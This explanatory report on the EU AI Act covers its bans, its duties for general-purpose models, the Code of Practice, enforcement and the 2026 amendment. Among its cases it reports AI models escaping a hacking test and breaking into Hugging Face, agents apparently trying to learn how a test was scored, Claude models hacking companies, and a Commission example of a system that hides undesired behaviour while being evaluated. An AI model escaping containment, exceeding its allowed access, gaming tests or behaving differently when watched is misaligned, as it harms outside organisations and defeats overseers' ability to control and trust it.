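Police may use a match only to confirm the identity of someone they were already looking for, and they may not take a decision that harms a person's legal position based on the match alone. They must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. The Commission publishes yearly figures on these uses.

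The ban covers only the use of these systems for live identification, so companies may still sell them. If police run recorded CCTV footage through the same software, the Act classes the system as high-risk instead of banning its use. From December 2027, the Act will generally require police to seek authorisation for this within 48 hours. Data protection law, not this ban, applies to shops that use live facial recognition for their own purposes. The European Commission notes that Denmark and Ireland may decide not to apply the ban, because they have opt-outs from parts of EU law on policing.

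Anyone who tests an AI system in real-world conditions must comply with the Act, unless they follow one of its special procedures for testing. The Commission gives the example of a municipality that tries out facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival.

### The two bans added in 2026

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend the Act contained no new bans. Users of the social network X then made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children with its chatbot, Grok, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In March, the Council and Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann,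 2026) supported a ban on behalf of the rights group AlgorithmWatch, arguing that existing law dealt mainly with how such images spread on platforms and not with how people make them.

The first new ban covers realistic images, video and audio that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, depict their intimate parts or depict them engaged in sexual activity. The typical case is a "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of a colleague into a nude. A virtual fitting room that shows someone in a swimsuit is lawful because it does not expose intimate parts. The ban also does not cover cartoons, or edits that do not make an existing picture more explicit, such as a new background.

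The ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent, and it covers wholly synthetic material as well as altered photographs of real children. It allows an exception where national law recognises a defence, such as for police who generate the material in an investigation or testers who check whether a system would produce it.

Both bans apply to any system that a provider designs for the forbidden purpose. General image generators are a harder case because those that can draw people can usually draw them naked. Their providers break the rules if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material without significant technical modification, and they have not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse,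 filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

A single image that a clever user extracts from a system would probably not prove a breach. But a provider that learns of a way round its safeguards must take reasonable steps to fix it. Which steps are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, since it can update a chatbot on its own website much more easily than a model that people have already downloaded. If a system's purpose is to make intimate images of consenting people, the provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

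Deployers break the bans only if they intend to make such material, so an employee whose image generator produces a nude by accident does not break them. The Act normally exempts purely personal use, but the European Commission does not count criminal activity as personal, so someone who makes these images at home may still be covered.

### Military, defence and national security

None of the ten bans applies to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, regardless of who does the work. For example, the Act does not cover a private contractor that runs live facial recognition to gather intelligence for an intelligence agency, but it does cover police who borrow the same system to look for a robber. A company that sells one system for both intelligence and police work must also comply.

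The boundary is hard to draw for terrorism. The Court of Justice treats preventing terrorism as part of national security, while Article 5 lists it among the purposes for which police may seek permission to use live facial recognition. Two organisations might therefore watch the same station for the same suspect, one with a court's permission and the other with no duties under the Act. The European Commission tries to limit the exclusion by insisting that the Act covers ordinary police work, including protecting public security. It also cites the Court's ruling that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The Act also covers the EU's police agency, Europol, and its border agency, Frontex.

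### Enforcement so far

The bans applied for six months before authorities could fine anyone for breaking them, because the penalty rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Member states had to appoint their supervisory authorities by the same date, and many were late. No authority is publicly known to have fined anyone under Article 5 by the end of 2025.

The best-known cases against such practices came under other laws. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. Poland dropped a system that profiled unemployed people after its constitutional court objected. Data protection authorities in France, Greece and Italy each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Those other laws apply alongside the Act, so a practice that Article 5 doesn't prohibit may still be illegal.

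National authorities enforce most of the bans, and anyone may complain to them. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendment makes the AI Office responsible for enforcement when an AI system is built into one of the largest online platforms. The AI Office would therefore deal with an image generator inside a large social network, while a national authority would usually deal with a small nudification app.

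### Objections from rights groups

Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and other groups wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. Parliament voted for one in June 2023, but national governments wanted exceptions for the police and largely got them. The groups object that police must scan everyone to find one suspect, and that cities will be tempted to use the cameras more widely once they are installed. Parliament's negotiators replied that the exceptions were narrow, with a fixed list of crimes and a judge's approval in advance. These safeguards are detailed, but they control searches and do little to stop a state from building a camera network.

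The main police argument for crime prediction is that it can help forces with few staff to act before a crime happens. The European Commission accepts this, but warns that predictions from historical data can repeat old biases and overlook a person's circumstances. As a compromise, the Act bans the crudest predictions and treats many of the others as high-risk.

Critics also dislike the requirement of significant harm in the first two bans. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that manipulation can do harm gradually, without any single event serious enough to meet the threshold. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by taking into account cumulative effects, including psychological harm that builds up over time. An authority would still have to link that harm to the system, which could be difficult if the user had other problems.

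The objection about migration seems the hardest to answer. Border control areas do not count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban on live facial recognition does not apply there. The Act also lets border guards use AI to infer travellers' emotions, which Parliament had wanted to forbid. The reasons for banning emotion recognition at work apply at least as strongly to an asylum seeker, who has even less power to refuse than an employee and may come from a culture the system's developers did not consider. The social scoring ban offers migrants some protection. The European Commission thinks it might apply to a camp that uses cameras and motion sensors to score which residents are likely to abscond. But the Commission would allow officials to use data on people's behaviour in a camp when deciding on their resettlement, as long as they follow migration law and treat people proportionately.

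### Practices, not capabilities

The bans depend on how a system is used, regardless of the model's type, its capability or the computing power its developer used. The same emotion recognition system is illegal when an employer uses it on staff, high-risk when a shop uses it on customers, and free of any duties for an autistic person who uses it at home to understand other people. The provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions doesn't have to remove that ability, but is expected to prohibit illegal uses in its terms and to act if it learns of them.

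The European Commission also says that developers may test manipulative functions before a product reaches the market, and that scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI.

The manipulation ban comes closest to a rule on how AI itself behaves, since it can apply when a system has learned to deceive without anyone intending it. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when people are evaluating it, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. This is illegal only if it meets the ban's other conditions, including likely significant harm. None of the ten bans prohibits a model merely because it could help someone design a dangerous virus. The Act addresses that kind of risk through separate duties for providers of the most capable models.

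## How does the Act regulate the most capable models?

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

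### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. This range is hard to measure, so in practice training compute serves as a guide. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, used to train a model. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the threshold as 10^23 operations, which many fairly small language models exceed.

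The provider must write two sets of documentation. The first covers how the provider trained and tested the model, and the AI Office can ask for it. The second explains what the model can and cannot do, and is for companies that build the model into their own products. For example, a firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants may well have built it on another company's language model, and without the second set the firm could hardly tell its customers how accurate the program is.

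The copyright policy must explain how the provider complies with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must find and respect notices that opt authors' and publishers' works out of data mining. The training data summary is public, but it describes the sources only in general terms. A newspaper might learn from it that a provider scraped its website, but a novelist might not learn whether the provider used a particular book.

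Providers of free and open-source models need the copyright policy and the summary, but not the documentation. The licence has to be genuine, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, and the provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. In October 2026 Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of its newest model, Muse Wonder. Constantin writes that this choice determines Meta's obligations under the Act, but it may matter less than that, because Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude. If so, the model almost certainly counts as having systemic risk, and Meta would have to document it either way.

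### The presumption of systemic risk

A model belongs in the higher class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because there is no agreed test for such capabilities, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower threshold.

Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

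training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

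6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is well over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would come to 6.3 × 10^24, below the threshold. But the formula covers only the main training run, and the Act counts all the compute used before release to make the model more capable, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A model estimated to be just under the threshold could therefore still exceed it.

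The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider should usually know in advance, because training such a model takes considerable planning. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that this reasoning appears in the Act's recitals.

### Exceptions in both directions

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but the bar is high. It needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission's 2025 guidelines expect these arguments to concern the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company whose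 expensive training run had produced a mediocre model could submit its poor test results, but a promise to sell it only to careful customers would presumably not be enough.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use the model. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence, according to a summary in the European Commission's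 *Article 52*.

### Why compute is an imperfect proxy

Compute is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before training ends, without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents 10^25 floating-point operations as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models. The Commission expects the set of covered models to change with the state of the art.

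The threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter warned of this problem in July 2025, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. The European Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Its *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

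Capable models can also fall below the line. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model above used 40 billion per token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the line. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Constantin mentions a distilled 30-billion-parameter model that Meta has released openly. By the formula, a model of that size would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the line, although it may have gained much of its ability from a far larger model.

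A model's capabilities also depend on what people connect it to after training. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An agent can do such damage only if it has tools and a way to reach other computers. A model's training compute is the same whether it answers questions in a chat window or runs as a thousand agents with access to a command line.

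The threshold is a reasonable first filter, since the Commission can include models below it and exempt models above it. It would work better if the Commission revised it regularly.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 sets out the duties for providers of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

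Providers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. A provider that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Any other provider has to show compliance by other means.

Under the safety chapter, a provider must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model could help people to carry out attacks or cause accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to design or acquire.
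- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** People could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter suggests many areas to consider, including major accidents, privacy, democratic processes, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". The provider decides which of these are systemic risks for its own model.

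### Risk tiers and the duty not to proceed

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios for how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For biological weapons, one suitable test is a human uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

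The provider compares the results with risk tiers defined in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached the highest one. A provider might place a model in the first tier if it helps novices no more than a search engine does, and in the second if it clearly raises their success rate in laboratory work. The framework must describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

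The framework also contains acceptance criteria, the provider's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable given the tier and the safeguards. The provider must justify these criteria and include a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and users can bypass its safeguards.

If a risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before going ahead. This duty resembles a red line on capabilities and, unlike the bans in Article 5, it covers development.

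However, providers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. CSET argues that they cannot adjust their tolerance before a release because they must define the risk tiers in advance. This seems a little optimistic, since a provider may update its framework if it records how and why, and no rule in the chapter forbids it to raise a threshold. The AI Office would receive the new version within five business days and could challenge it. Even so, two companies could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

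AI companies were making such rules for themselves before the Code existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with several companies' frameworks, including spring 2025 versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. One argument for building on these frameworks is that companies know their models best, and regulators would have struggled to set sound limits for a risk such as loss of control. But a company under commercial pressure has a reason to set loose limits.

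The chapter's security rules are more specific. A provider must protect its model from insiders and from outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It must also prepare for any other attackers it expects, which could include foreign intelligence services. These rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

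### What providers report to the AI Office

A signatory must give the AI Office its full framework and, by the time it releases a model, a Model Report. The report must describe the model, give the results of the risk assessment, explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable and state what would undermine that reasoning. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office need not rely on summary scores. Finally, the provider must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

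The provider generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release.

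The public sees much less, because providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

Providers must also report serious incidents in which their model was involved, directly or indirectly. The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement:

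| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The provider then has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

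### Who has signed the Code

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter may not affect them. The initial list was slightly longer, with about 26 signatories (Euronews, 2025).

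xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article. These companies still have to comply with the Act for any general-purpose model they place on the EU market, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

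### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the relevant articles. The Commission can:

- **Request information (Article 91).** It can demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance.
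- **Evaluate a model (Article 92).** It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has is insufficient or it needs to investigate systemic risks. A regulation on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to specify how and by when the provider must give access.
- **Require corrective measures (Article 93).** It can tell the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can first discuss the problem with the provider, and make any commitments the provider offers binding.
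- **Remove a model from the market (also Article 93).** It can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that this was for "extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
- **Impose fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

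A provider can be fined for refusing an information request even if its model is safe, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, within weeks of gaining this power, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

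Evaluations may be harder to carry out because they require staff who understand the most advanced models. Stan reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

It is also unclear how far these powers reach before a model is released. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's exclusion for research and development before market release also applies to general-purpose models, but the Code covers a model's whole life, including development. A provider that sells a model in the EU can hardly object to questions about how it developed that model. The Commission would have a weaker case if a company kept a model in-house and never sold it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that this uncertainty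 has arisen in the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside organisations.

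## What has happened since the Act came into force?

The EU planned to apply the Act in stages between 2025 and 2027. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which make up much of the Act, six days before the first of them were due.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
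| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but content generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Bans on AI for intimate images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| A regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
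| Systems that are high-risk because of their purpose | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

(A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision.)

The postponement could be permanent for some systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027, for example, could go on selling the same version to new employers for years without meeting the requirements, while a rival that launches in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. The original cut-off for such programs was August 2026, so the amendment extends the exemption to another 16 months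 of new products. Most software changes often, which should limit the effect, but the rule gives providers a reason to put off major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, according to the recitals of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without the standards, each provider would have had to decide for itself what level of accuracy was "appropriate", without knowing whether the authorities would agree.

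Some providers would have had no lawful way to sell even a good product. Without standards or a substitute from the Commission, a company that sells face recognition software needs a notified body to assess the software. But a member state has to set up an authority before it can approve any notified bodies, and many had not done so. Hanane Taidi, who heads a trade association for testing and inspection companies, made this point in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

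The Commission also faced political pressure to delay the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused. In September Mario Draghi, a former European Central Bank president who had written a report for the Commission on EU competitiveness, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the delay in November.

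Meanwhile, the US government was attacking EU technology rules in general. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that August President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. It is hard to tell how much this affected the AI Act. The European Commission based its proposal on consultations about missing standards and delays in setting up authorities and assessment bodies, and these problems existed regardless of US pressure. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, also wanted the EU to raise the compute threshold for models with systemic risk, but the EU did not raise it.

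Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", Armangau reports. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny somebody a loan without their knowledge. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird said the Commission had bypassed the usual impact assessments, and that legislators might be reluctant to rewrite laws they had only just passed.

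The legislators amended the Act quickly by EU standards. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates Parliament's first amendments to 26 March and its final vote to 16 June. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They had little time to settle this, because without an amendment the high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August with no standards in place. The amendment took effect on 27 July.

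The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council removed that condition and made those the fixed start dates. Companies can plan around them, but the rules will apply even if the standards don't exist yet.

### What the amendment loosened and tightened

Apart from the dates, the biggest concessions went to manufacturers. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component and left AI in machinery mainly to machinery law. It also lets the Commission limit particular requirements for other products if existing safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission may not use this power to reduce protection, but "equivalent" is open to interpretation, and makers of medical devices, lifts and toys can be expected to argue that their existing rules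 qualify.

Smaller changes reduce paperwork. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. Providers who decide that an Annex III system poses no significant risk must still register it, but they no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons in the database. This saves them little work, since they must still write the reasons down, and journalists and rejected applicants will find it harder to see why a company thought its system harmless.

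The amendment weakened only one duty that was already in force, the duty to train staff in AI, which had applied since February 2025. An online guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, states that the EU rolled back nothing that was already in force, which is true except for this duty.

Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission wanted to abolish registration for the exempted systems altogether. It also wanted to let companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias whenever this was "necessary", but Parliament and the Council restored the requirement that it be "strictly necessary".

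The amendment tightened the Act mainly by adding the two bans and giving the AI Office more control over AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. The AI Office now supervises most systems built on a model from the same corporate group, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order a company to keep data, and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

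### How ready the authorities are

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming supervisory authorities, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. The figure may slightly overstate the delay, since a state could have appointed its authorities without notifying the Commission. More states have probably reported since. Still, these authorities enforce most of the bans, which had applied for over a year by then. A worker in one of the other 19 countries whose employer was illegally monitoring their emotions might not have known where to complain.

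The AI Office is also short of staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Office had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The Office can hire outside experts and borrow staff from national authorities. But the amendment has given it many more systems to supervise, and the recital that calls for the Commission to provide "adequate" staff includes no budget.

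Some of the supporting structure is in place. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may lead to fines. It covers, for example, how a provider must give access to its model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

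### The first requests to AI companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The evaluation unit has roughly one member for each company, though many of the companies may have no model with systemic risk.

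Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office now expected companies to have checked whether the rules applied to their models, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks.

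Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the requests to the most advanced providers in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

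### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems, Stan reports. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests.

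The break-in is close to the kind of event that the Act's rules on systemic risk were written for. It fits best under serious cybersecurity breaches in the Code of Practice. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had five days to report the break-in after learning that its models were involved.

Accounts differ on when the EU found out. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them before the incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post. The officials were better placed to know, but they also had a reason to seem well informed. Neither account gives a date for OpenAI's report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the five-day limit.

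At that point the Commission could ask questions but not compel answers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and so far it has used only the power to demand information. In September its spokesperson told providers to "get their house in order", Cornelißen reports. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. The same day, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

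In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk summarises. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The first question suggests that four months after the break-in the Commission was still unsure how many incidents had occurred.

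Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the two companies' replies.

Any case will probably depend on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a product reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in October thought the exclusion covered the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second view seems more persuasive if the models were already on sale, but the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

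The purpose of the exclusion also matters. Legislators can reasonably exclude laboratory tests that affect nobody outside the laboratory, but these tests had effects outside it. A court would still have to start from the text, which makes no explicit exception to the exclusion for tests with such effects.

Timing is also a problem. OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet fine it. The Commission might have a stronger case if it relied on weaknesses in risk assessment or security that continued into August.

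### Hollowed out or made workable?

Besides the delay itself, critics of the amendment can point out that the EU changed the high-risk rules before anybody had tried them, because of problems that its own institutions and member states had largely caused. Companies that prepared on time gained nothing over those that waited. The EU will also find it harder to convince companies that it won't move the deadline again, since it did so this time with a few days left.

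The argument that the amendment made the Act workable rests on what legislators kept. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the underlying duties, such as risk management, documentation and conformity assessment, are unchanged. People who apply for loans or jobs before December 2027 will not have these protections, as Norwood feared, but laws on discrimination and data protection still cover them. The rules for the most capable models also did not change, although the largest American companies wanted these relaxed the most.

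Judging by the text alone, the second reading seems closer to the truth. Without a standard to follow or a body to check compliance, providers couldn't have shown that they met the requirements, so the requirements would have protected few people in August 2026.

The worry about hollowing out has more force when it comes to enforcement. In November three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them, for instance on how much compute a company has used. With 36 evaluators, the AI Office can do only a limited amount of this work.

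The new dates for high-risk systems also leave little room for delay. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with product safety laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after they are sold. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring software will then have three months before the rules apply. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce requirements that few companies know how to meet or postpone them a second time.

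## Why is the Act proposed as a model, and what do critics say of its design?

Supporters began recommending the AI Act to other countries before the EU had adopted it. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the law, expected it to serve as a "blueprint" for governments worldwide, according to Digital Watch's *MEP Benifei foresees EU AI Act as model for global AI regulations*. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* quotes the Council's 2024 statement that the Act "can set a global standard". Outside Europe, an opinion piece in The Manila Times (2024) praised the way the Act sorts AI by risk, and an editorial in India's Business Standard described it as "a reasonable baseline" for a global consensus and called for similar legislation in India.

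### The case for copying it

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists five options for regulating AI, ranging from a voluntary label to requirements for all AI. One option was to pass separate laws for particular uses, such as hiring tools or face recognition. The Commission instead chose one law for all sectors, with requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary codes for the rest. Programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers and mark exams raise much the same questions about data, documentation and oversight. Legislators who wrote a separate law for each might define AI in three different ways, and would probably act only after something had gone wrong.

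Supporters also like that the Act leaves most AI alone. Putting a spam filter through the same checks as a hiring program would cost a lot and protect few people. Industry and public authorities agreed with this limit when the Commission consulted them, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object.

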